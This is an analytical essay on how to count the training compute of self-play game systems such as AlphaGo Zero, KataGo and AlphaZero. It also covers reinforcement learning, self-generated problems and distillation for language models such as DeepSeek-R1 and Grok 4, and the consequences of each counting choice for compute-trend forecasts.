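Epoch AI set the two systems aside in 2024 as "non-central examples of modern machine learning". The description was fair by then, because the largest models were language models that learned mainly from human text. Sevilla and colleagues had also found no consistent compute trend among game systems. They suggested that the data might be too sparse, that each game might be a separate domain, or that researchers had not pursued progress in games as systematically as in other areas. If developers weren't building ever larger game players, one large Go program is weak evidence about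 the size of the next training run. DeepMind's next Go program, AlphaZero, used less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

But Epoch AI made this judgement more than six years after AlphaGo Zero appeared, and it would have looked odd earlier. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, named language modelling and game playing as the AI fields then attracting the most attention and investment. They counted AlphaZero and OpenAI Five among the systems trained at close to the peak scale of 2018. A participant in an online discussion of model sizes said that the biggest experiments were in vision from 2012 to 2015, in games from 2015 to 2019, and in language after that. On this view, each period has its own typical system, so a trend that covers all three has to include games. If researchers remove the systems whose field later lost favour, the remaining ones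 will always look typical.

Epoch AI's other reason for excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero was that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. This is less distinctive now that language models train partly on their own outputs. It also applies to AlphaZero, which Epoch AI did not exclude. Epoch AI called the two excluded systems "compute outliers", and the amount of compute they used probably mattered more to the decision than their training method. An unusually large amount of compute can be a good reason to remove a system, but it is a statistical reason, and a researcher who relies on it should apply it to every model in the sample.

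### Comparing like with like

A chart that shows both AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero compares different quantities, because AlphaGo Zero's full compute count includes the work of making its training data and AlexNet's total does not.

In the same online discussion, one participant noted that AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. The length of a Go game seemed to explain only about two of the five. Others pointed to the tree search and to AlphaZero's convolutional layers, which apply each parameter at all 361 points of the board. Another participant made this argument, noting that AlphaZero's figure included the self-play games as well as training, while AlexNet's covered only training. This participant argued that the two figures would be much closer if both systems were trained on human examples.

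The published settings for AlphaZero's Go run allow a check, again assuming 200 moves a game:

| | AlexNet | AlphaZero, Go | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per forward pass | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 11 |
| Examples learned from, counting repeats | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 27 |
| Learning compute (FLOP) | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 300 |
| Generation compute (FLOP) | None | 5.7 × 10²² | – |
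| Total (FLOP) | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²² | 120,000 |

AlphaZero's larger network and greater number of examples account for about half of the gap in orders of magnitude, and generating the games accounts for the rest.

One argument for including self-play games is that DeepMind's chips performed the operations and DeepMind paid for them. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces the caption of OpenAI's 2018 chart, which describes an attempt to estimate "the number of actual operations performed". By that standard, the total should include the self-play games but not the work of taking and labelling AlexNet's photographs, which no computer performed. The difference between the two totals reflects a real difference in method, since AlexNet's data came from human labour and DeepMind's came from computation.

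A supervised model's compute total also leaves out the work of the people who wrote its training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying the writers of the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Counting self-play multiplies AlphaGo Zero's total by about 490, which is within the same range, so a supervised model's total may omit as much as a learning-only count omits for AlphaGo Zero. However, the estimate is of what developers ought to pay. They have collected most of their text from the internet for almost nothing, and a forecast of actual spending should use what they paid.

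If free text runs short, developers will have to pay writers or generate data by computation. Generating data turns a data cost into a compute cost, which a count of learning compute alone would leave out.

### Splitting the count

In the online exchange, a participant responded to the point about AlexNet and AlphaZero by proposing to separate the compute needed for gradient updates from the "compute needed to create data of sufficient quality", instead of treating training compute as one quantity. The participant suggested that the compute for gradient updates was the stable quantity.

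That is plausible for the game systems, because the depth of search changes generation compute but not learning compute.

| System | Learning (FLOP) | Generation (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | None |
| KataGo, 19-day run | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | just under 2 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaZero, Go | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 5.7 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10²² | about 2 × 10²² |

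OpenAI Five used about 100 times as much learning compute as AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero used between three and four times as much compute in total. A chart with one number per system can show only one of these comparisons.

The phrase "of sufficient quality" makes the second part harder to define than the first. A developer can generate the same number of positions with a shallower search and get worse training data, or find a better method and get equally good data with less compute. The compute used for generation therefore depends on the developer's skill as well as the difficulty of the task.

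### What self-play compute buys in board games

If more self-play compute predictably produces stronger players, leaving it out of training compute trends omits part of what forecasters want to measure. Two sets of experiments with AlphaZero's method provide evidence on whether it does.

Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, rated them by playing them against one another, and took the best rating at each level of compute. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. Perfect play needed seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. Jones could also predict results on larger boards from a fit to smaller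 ones, and the error shrank as the fit included more board sizes.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row in which each turn ends with the rotation of a quarter of the board. They rated 1,326 agents for the first game and 714 for the second, and repeated each training run six times. They expressed the results in terms of playing strength, a number defined so that:

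expected score of A against B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(strength), plus a constant. In both games, the strength of the best agents grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, so ten times the compute added 400 × 0.55 = 220 Elo points.

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in compute | 500 | 220 |
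| Expected score with twice the opponent's compute | 70% | 59% |
| Expected score with ten times the opponent's compute | 95% | 78% |

*Jones rounds the 70% to two thirds.*

Neumann and Gros counted only generation compute, which they calculated by multiplying the number of updates, the new positions generated per update, the simulations per move and the compute per forward pass. They left out the compute used for learning because their agents made about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass.

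Neumann and Gros's result gives only limited support for counting generation. Every agent searched 300 positions per move and generated the same number of new positions per update. Learning compute was therefore a fixed fraction of generation compute in all the runs, and the same exponent would have appeared if they had counted only learning. Jones also kept the search at 64 positions and used a constant batch size. The experiments show that strength rises predictably when generation and learning compute grow together, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

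Experiments that vary the search give better evidence for the value of generation itself. Wu ran two-day versions of KataGo's training with fixed limits of between 100 and 600 positions per move, and none learned as efficiently as the version that mixed deep and shallow searches, so how a system spends its generation compute affects how fast it learns. Hernandez and Brown also guessed that a scaled-up version of DQN, which used no search, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute to reach AlphaGo's level at Go. If that is roughly right, search was a compute-efficient way to become strong at Go, even though the total compute was very large.

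The main objection to relying on these laws is that each holds within one game. An Elo rating compares players of the same game, so a 500-point gain at Hex can't be converted into an improvement in translation. More compute also adds nothing once play is perfect. Jones warned that the smooth relationship might be unique to Hex. Neumann and Gros found equally smooth relationships in other games, but with an exponent less than half as large, and they could not explain the difference. It might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

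Jones's experiments were also small, with runs on the largest board capped at 10¹⁷ FLOP, about three million times less than AlphaGo Zero's total. For full-sized Go, KataGo's main run gives a rough figure of 860 rating points per tenfold increase in self-play GPU-days. Its rating rose by 1,350 points between its first network, after about 12 GPU-days, and its last, after about 440. This is only one run, and the network also grew during it, so it does not establish a scaling law.

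Neumann and Gros tried extending their law to DeepMind's systems. They found that the best network size grew as compute to the power of about 0.62, and that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the law predicts. If the law applies to Go, DeepMind could have trained stronger players in the same time by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros note that both systems improved very little late in training, which is consistent with their networks being too small. They also give reasons to doubt this, including that Go is more complex and the network design is different, and point out that a smaller network lets a program search faster during a match.

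This comparison depends on whether self-play compute is counted. Neumann and Gros used published totals that included self-play, as their definition of compute requires. If they had used only AlphaGo Zero's learning compute, which is about 490 times lower, the predicted best size would have fallen by a factor of 490^0.62, or about 47, and most of the apparent shortfall would have disappeared. A researcher who repeated the analysis with the figure now in Epoch AI's table would wrongly conclude that DeepMind had chosen nearly the right size.

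### Cheaper successors

AlphaGo Zero's total is a poor guide to the compute that its level of play requires. Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth as much. AlphaZero's whole run took 4.4 times less compute, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates:

4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 8

The factor of 4.4 agrees fairly well with the published settings, which give a factor of about 5.5. AlphaZero used a network half the size, searched half as many positions per move and played 21 million games instead of 29 million.

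KataGo's fiftyfold saving in compute over ELF OpenGo was larger still. To find out where it came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time. Each of the six techniques had sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, or together about nine. Wu thinks this is too low, because several techniques helped more as training went on. Two of the six, including predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, rely on knowledge of Go and together contribute a factor of about 2.6. The other four might work for other problems and contribute about 3.6.

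These gains are a reason for caution about the Go totals, but supervised learning has had large gains too. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less after only three years. Nobody removes AlexNet from compute charts on those grounds. (Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the rates directly, since the gain in Go came mostly from one research group over a short period.)

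More efficient methods did not keep training compute low either. KataGo's developers used the efficiency gains to train a stronger player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's original training at 513 GPU-days and the training of its later networks at more than 15,000, which is nearly 30 times as much and more than half of what ELF OpenGo used.

### What a company could and would spend

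Another argument for inclusion is that AlphaGo Zero is evidence about budgets. However the compute was used, the run showed that a company had the chips and was willing to use them on a single project. Carey accordingly used it as the starting point for a forecast of when the largest experiments would become unaffordable. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the large-scale models in general to a "drastic departure in funding", and suggest that the most compute-intensive models may deserve the most attention because they are most likely to advance the field.

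They also doubted whether such projects belonged to a trend at all. They collected rough cost estimates for three of them:

| System | Estimated cost | Possible return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $35 million | Publicity |
| AlphaStar (2019) | $12 million | Publicity |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | Publicity and sales |

Media attention might have justified the cost of the two game-playing systems, whereas OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that an outsider could not tell whether the milestone AlphaGo represented made it a unique project. They say record-setting budgets are more representative of expensive efforts to advance the state of the art than of the general trend in compute.

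The costs in the table fall by a factor of nearly eight in three years, which fits the idea of a showcase that nobody needed to repeat. But the AlphaGo Zero figure is Huang's and probably assumes four times too many chips. Correcting for that lowers it to about $9 million, which is still around twice the cost of GPT-3 but less than that of AlphaStar, so the costs no longer fall steadily. The three estimates also come from different people using different methods, so they can't show whether budgets were rising or falling.

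AlphaGo Zero is also weaker evidence of what a company could train than its total compute suggests. Self-play games do not depend on one another, so thousands of chips can play them with little communication. Leela Zero, another reimplementation of AlphaZero, generated its games over years through a distributed online project. Training a very large language model, however, requires many chips to work on the same network and exchange results constantly. Sevilla and colleagues list the difficulty of building such clusters, and the need for specialist engineers, among the possible reasons for slower growth after 2016.

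Epoch AI similarly suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. AlphaGo Zero used 30 times that much compute in 2017, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so Google already had enough chips. But only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of this went to learning, so the run doesn't show that Google could have trained a single network with 3 × 10²³ FLOP of learning.

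### Testing four remedies

Excluding the AlphaGo systems is the easiest remedy, and it keeps two extreme points from distorting a short trend. However, the reason for excluding them must be applied to other models as well. A rule against game-playing systems would also remove OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Excluding systems that generate most of their own data would also remove AlphaZero, and could eventually remove the most important language models. Exclusion therefore works best when the researcher limits the sample in advance to one kind of system, as Epoch AI does in its current estimate for frontier language models.

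Including the systems and counting every operation has the advantage of using a literal definition that treats AlphaGo Zero and Libratus alike. But this approach requires information that papers often omit, such as the average length of a game, and researchers must correct OpenAI Five's published figure before putting it on the same chart. It also keeps the outliers, so researchers need a fitting method that can handle them.

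Counting only learning compute makes AlphaGo Zero comparable with AlexNet, and usually requires only the network's size, the batch size and the number of updates. But it leaves out most of what self-play researchers try to improve. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about 50 times less self-play compute, but only about 7 times less learning compute. Developers can also keep the count low by putting extra compute into search. If DeepMind had doubled AlphaGo Zero's search to 3,200 positions per move and played the same number of games, total compute would have nearly doubled while learning compute stayed the same.

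Reporting both parts keeps all of this information and lets readers recover any of the other counts. The error in the generation figure, perhaps a factor of two for AlphaGo Zero, is small compared with the factor of 490 between the two parts. Some computation fits neither part. For example, KataGo's run used one or two GPUs for learning and another two only for test games between successive networks. Libratus's computation can't be divided into the two parts. A researcher could handle such cases with a third column or a note.

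A trend line still needs one number for each system, so reporting both parts leaves the choice of number to whoever fits the line. This is an improvement because the right number depends on the question.

### Which count suits which question

| Question | What to count | Keep the AlphaGo systems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How large a run can a developer carry out? | Learning and generation | Yes, as evidence of a level already reached |
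| How much will developers spend, and how many chips will they need? | All hardware, in chip-hours or dollars | Yes |
| How capable will general-purpose AI become? | Learning and generation, within one kind of system | No |
| How much human data will AI need? | Learning and generation separately | Yes |

**The largest feasible run.** AlphaGo Zero showed in late 2017 that a run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP was possible. A forecaster who counted only the compute used for learning would have underestimated what a company could already do by a factor of nearly 50. However, extending the trend line through AlphaGo Zero led to forecasts that were hundreds of times too high. Learning compute is the better measure for estimating the largest single network that a developer can train on closely connected chips.

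For estimates of spending and chip demand, the purpose of an operation doesn't matter, because a chip costs as much when it plays games as when it updates parameters. At most two of the 28 GPUs in KataGo's run were updating networks, so a forecast that counted only those would miss at least 26. Even a full count of the network's FLOP can mislead, because it leaves out hardware such as the CPUs that ran Dota 2 for OpenAI Five, so chip-hours or dollars are safer units.

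**General capability.** AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so neither its total compute nor its learning compute measures a general ability. This complicates Hernandez and Brown's estimate of "effective compute". They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute reported by OpenAI by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and concluded that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective compute in 2018 as in 2012. The growth figure depends on self-play in Go, while the efficiency figure comes from image classifiers. If AlphaGo Zero's learning compute replaces its total, the same calculation gives an increase of about 35,000 times.

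A trend fitted to language models alone avoids this problem, but it should still include any compute those models use to generate their own training data, if that compute improves them. Performance also depends on more than training compute. In Jones's experiments, a player with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search during a match.

Excluding self-play systems would discard the best evidence that computation can replace human examples. Reporting the compute used to generate games separately from the compute used to train the network shows how much computation replaced those examples, and lets a forecaster work out a price. Dividing the estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost by its 29 million games gives between 2 cents and $1.20 per game. The low figure counts only electricity and wear on the chips, while the high one uses Huang's rental estimate.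 Neumann and Gros found that larger networks became stronger than smaller ones on the same number of positions, so a developer who is short of data can use compute for a larger network as well as for more games. These prices apply to Go, where a program can determine the winner from the rules at almost no cost. In a field without such a test, a developer may have to pay people to judge the results.

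## Language models trained on their own outputs

AlphaGo Zero used almost 500 times as much computation to generate its games as to learn from them. Language models now also learn from text they write themselves, mostly solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Generating this text usually takes about a third as many operations as learning from it, but can still occupy most of the chips.

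### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known results or programming exercises with tests.

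The model first writes several solutions to the same problem. Each solution is a rollout, and a checker gives each one a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with a method called GRPO, which scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The updated model then writes solutions to the next batch of problems.

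If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, although generating the solutions took as much computation as usual.

### What a rollout costs

A forward pass through a model with P parameters takes about 2P FLOP per token, because it involves about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The model generates each token with one forward pass. Training on a token takes a forward and a backward pass, or about 6P FLOP in total. For models that use only part of their network for each token, P counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

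If the model learns from every token once, generation's share of the total is:

2P ÷ (2P + 6P) = 25%

If the model learns from only a fraction f of the tokens it generates, the share is 2 ÷ (2 + 6f).

| Use of generated tokens | Generation ÷ learning | Generation's share of operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each token used twice | 0.17 | 14% |
| Each token used once | 0.33 | 25% |
| Half the tokens used once | 0.67 | 40% |
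| A quarter used once | 1.3 | 57% |
| A tenth used once | 3.3 | 77% |
| One in 1,470 used once | 490 | 99.8% |

The last row matches AlphaGo Zero, which ran its network about 1,600 times for each position it stored. A language model runs once for each token and can then learn from that token. A developer who made the model search through thousands of continuations and trained it only on the best one would move back toward AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

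Two details raise the share of computation spent outside learning. GRPO discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, so DeepSeek's system also ran that copy on each rollout. This extra forward pass per token raises the share from 25% to 40%. Long texts also require more computation, because the model must process each new token in relation to all earlier ones. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that, at the lengths used in training, generating each token with DeepSeek-V3 took 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of 2.

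### Why generation takes most of the chip time

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe runs on 80 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Of these, 64 generated rollouts and 16 updated the model. Generation therefore used 80% of the chips for what the formula puts at 25% of the operations. If the model learned from every token once, each training GPU performed about 12 times as many operations as each generating GPU:

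(6 ÷ 16) ÷ (2 ÷ 64) = 12

The gap arises because a model must generate tokens one at a time. At each step, a chip reads the network's parameters from memory to produce one more token per rollout, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When the model is trained on a finished rollout, all the tokens already exist, so the chip can process them together. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips may sit idle while the longest ones finish.

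Khatri and colleagues reduced this idle time by letting the GPUs that generate text run continuously instead of in separate rounds. The model reached about the same eventual performance in fewer GPU-hours. Forecasts of chip demand should include this reduction, even though it would barely change a count of operations.

Their whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and its longest run used 100,000. Each update in the standard setup drew on 48 mathematical problems with 16 rollouts each. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of correct solutions with an S-shaped curve:

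gain in success rate = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute in GPU-hours, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the curve closely predicted the results for the next 50,000 and gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

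Khatri and colleagues measure C as time on all the GPUs, so it includes every rollout, even those they discarded. They left a problem out of the update if all its rollouts earned the same reward. They also stopped giving the model problems it already solved at least 90% of the time, which avoided some wasted generation.

### DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from it, at 4.0 × 10²⁴. The difference matches the estimate in Epoch AI's article on R1, which multiplies the number of updates, problems per update, rollouts per problem, tokens per rollout, active parameters and FLOP per parameter:

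8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Half of the final 8 is for generation and half for the backward pass. If the database entry comes from this calculation, as seems likely from the numbers, it includes rollouts. Epoch AI's entry for AlphaGo Zero leaves out the equivalent computation.

Epoch AI had to guess the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work and called it the largest source of uncertainty. Later in 2025, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the GPU time:

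| Stage | H800 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model | 101,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 |
| Total | 147,000 |

These hours include rollouts, because the same 512 GPUs alternated between generating solutions, scoring them and updating the model. The hours exclude preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

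Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip, so R1 added 5.5% to the GPU time. At pretraining's rate of operations per hour, R1's training would have used 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, since chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero alone can't be right, because R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU hours would yield only about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP even at the full peak speed Epoch AI assumes for the chip.

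The guessed batch size probably explains most of the error. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero with 512 rollouts per update (16 for each of 32 problems), while Epoch AI's calculation assumed 65,536. If the full-size model used the same batch size as the smaller one for 10,000 updates, its reinforcement learning took less than 10²² FLOP. This lower estimate is uncertain too, because it would mean the GPUs ran at under 2% of peak speed, which is low even for reinforcement learning.

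Replacing Epoch AI's added 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning with 1.9 × 10²³ lowers R1's total from 4.0 × 10²⁴ to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.05 orders of magnitude. Pretraining made up so much of the total that even a large error in the reinforcement learning estimate would barely change R1's position on a chart.

### Grok 4

Reinforcement learning was a much larger part of Grok 4's training. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company ran it "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The announcement doesn't give the number of operations or GPU-hours. It also doesn't specify whether "scale" refers to operations, chip time or cost, or whether the comparison includes rollouts.

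Other statements from xAI are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2. Since Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Musk's statement would imply 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Grok 4, six times Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶. Musk's figure is easier to reconcile with that estimate if it combines two tenfold increases and the second, from Grok 3 to Grok 4, applied only to reinforcement learning.

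Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large, Epoch AI's estimate leaves 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30% of the total, for reinforcement learning. Other readings of xAI's phrase give different totals:

| Meaning of "pretraining scale" | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As many operations as pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
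| As much chip time, with a third as many operations per hour | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| As much chip time, with a quarter as many | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI's estimate probably includes rollouts because it is based on an assumed 246 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cover generation as well as learning. Epoch AI warns that both the hours and the FLOP figure are very uncertain, since xAI's public statements are often vague. Together, the two figures imply that the GPUs averaged 57% of their usual 16-bit peak speed, which would be high for pretraining and very high for reinforcement learning. Lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster, could account for some of this.

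### Self-play with "zero data"

DeepSeek and xAI still needed collections of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it is given part of this and has to work out the rest: the output from the program and input, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python then checks the answer.

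The solver earns a reward for being right. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each new task several times and calculates:

proposer's reward = 1 − solver's average success rate

The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task that the solver solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. This pushes the proposer toward tasks that are hard but possible. The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it.

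| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

*Each score averages results on human-written tests of programming and mathematics.*

The 7B coder model scored 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 of them. But the Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a method that used human problems. The benefit evidently depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

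All of these models began with pretraining on enormous amounts of human text and code. "Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning stage, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human data at any stage. According to DeepSeek, pretraining matters so much because it exposes the model to many examples of reasoning, so the model can write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

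By a rough count, the zero-data stage adds little to a model's training compute. Each update in *Absolute Zero* used 384 outputs, half of them proposed tasks and half solutions. Under generous assumptions of 1,000 updates, 8,000 tokens per output, and eight extra attempts at every proposed task to score it, a 7-billion-parameter model would use 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generation and 1.3 × 10²⁰ for learning. The extra attempts bring generation's share to about 63%, but the whole stage uses less than a thousandth of the model's pretraining compute, which was roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP if it scaled with size from Epoch AI's entry for Qwen2.5-32B.

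Later systems vary the design. R-Zero trains one copy of a model (the challenger) to set mathematical questions and another (the solver) to answer them. It rewards the challenger for questions on which the solver's answers disagree. *SPADE* (2026), which proposes its own self-play method, notes that R-Zero stops improving after a few rounds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, which adds software tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This avoids the need for an outside checker, but training will reinforce any mistake the model makes most of the time. *G-Zero* (2026) extends zero-data self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

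Some related methods reintroduce human material. *Learning What to Practice* describes R-Few as using labelled examples, and SPICE and DARC as writing questions from existing documents. For compute accounting, the distinction matters less than the number of extra attempts, which determines how much a method generates for each token it learns from.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, unlike self-play, a student model learns from text generated by a separate teacher model. An estimate of the student's training compute could include the compute used to generate that text, and perhaps also the compute used to train the teacher.

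DeepSeek created about 800,000 examples while developing R1 and used them to fine-tune six smaller models, including one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion tokens altogether. DeepSeek trained each student on them two or three times, so fine-tuning the 32B model took:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 6.4 billion tokens × 2 or 3 passes ≈ 2.5 to 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

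With 37 billion active parameters, the teacher would have needed about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to write that many tokens once. DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the examples would come to between 1.4 and 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if the chips ran at 5 to 20% of their peak speed, which suggests that the teacher did more than write the tokens once. Discarded drafts could explain the difference.

| What the student's total includes | Total (FLOP) |
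| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| Also the pretraining of Qwen2.5-32B | 3.50 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the writing of the examples | about 3.51 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's own training | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

Counting the compute the teacher used to generate text barely changes the total here. Counting the teacher's training more than doubles it, an increase of 0.33 orders of magnitude. For a student with a twentieth of the pretraining compute, counting the teacher's training would multiply the total by about 24.

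Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger "teacher" model that writes data for it. A forecaster who uses compute to predict capability has a good reason to include the teacher's training, because the student gets part of its ability from the teacher and will otherwise look surprisingly capable for its compute. But including it in every student's total would count the same compute more than once. R1's training would appear in six totals besides its own, and anyone adding them up to estimate chip demand would get a number far too high.

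DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A strict rule would assign part of OpenAI's computation to DeepSeek-V3, but nobody has the information to work out how much.

The best compromise is to include the teacher's writing in the student's total and list the teacher's training separately. The writing is computation done to produce the student's data, much like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, and the EU's guidelines already count synthetic data generation. It can also be a large part of the total. If the student learns from every token the teacher writes:

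teacher's generation ÷ student's learning = teacher's active parameters ÷ (3 × student's active parameters × passes through the data)

The ratio of generation compute to training compute is about 0.15 for the 32B student and 3.3 for a student one-tenth the size of its teacher that sees the data once. A developer who pretrained such a small student mainly on synthetic text would therefore use more compute to generate the data than to train on it, and the standard formula would miss most of the computation.

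### How large the share is now

Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that until recently most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, later training would use as much compute as pretraining in eight months, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to end within about a year.

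Published figures since then vary widely:

- Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the GPU time for pretraining. They also report increases of about tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4.
- *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a breakdown for a model that its developers built by continuing the pretraining of an existing one. Reinforcement learning took 763 of about 53,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4%, while supervised fine-tuning took 32%.
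- Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) relays a statement from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model.

Cursor's statement doesn't establish that frontier laboratories generally now use more compute after pretraining than during it, as the consultancy Digital Applied concludes. A company that starts from a modest existing model can exceed that model's pretraining compute much more easily than one that pretrains at the largest scale. xAI's claim about Grok 4 is vague but more relevant to the frontier, and it suggests that the two stages were roughly equal in at least one sense by mid-2025. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, instead describes laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with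 pretraining. On this evidence, the share of frontier training compute used after pretraining in late 2026 could be anywhere from a modest fraction to more than half.

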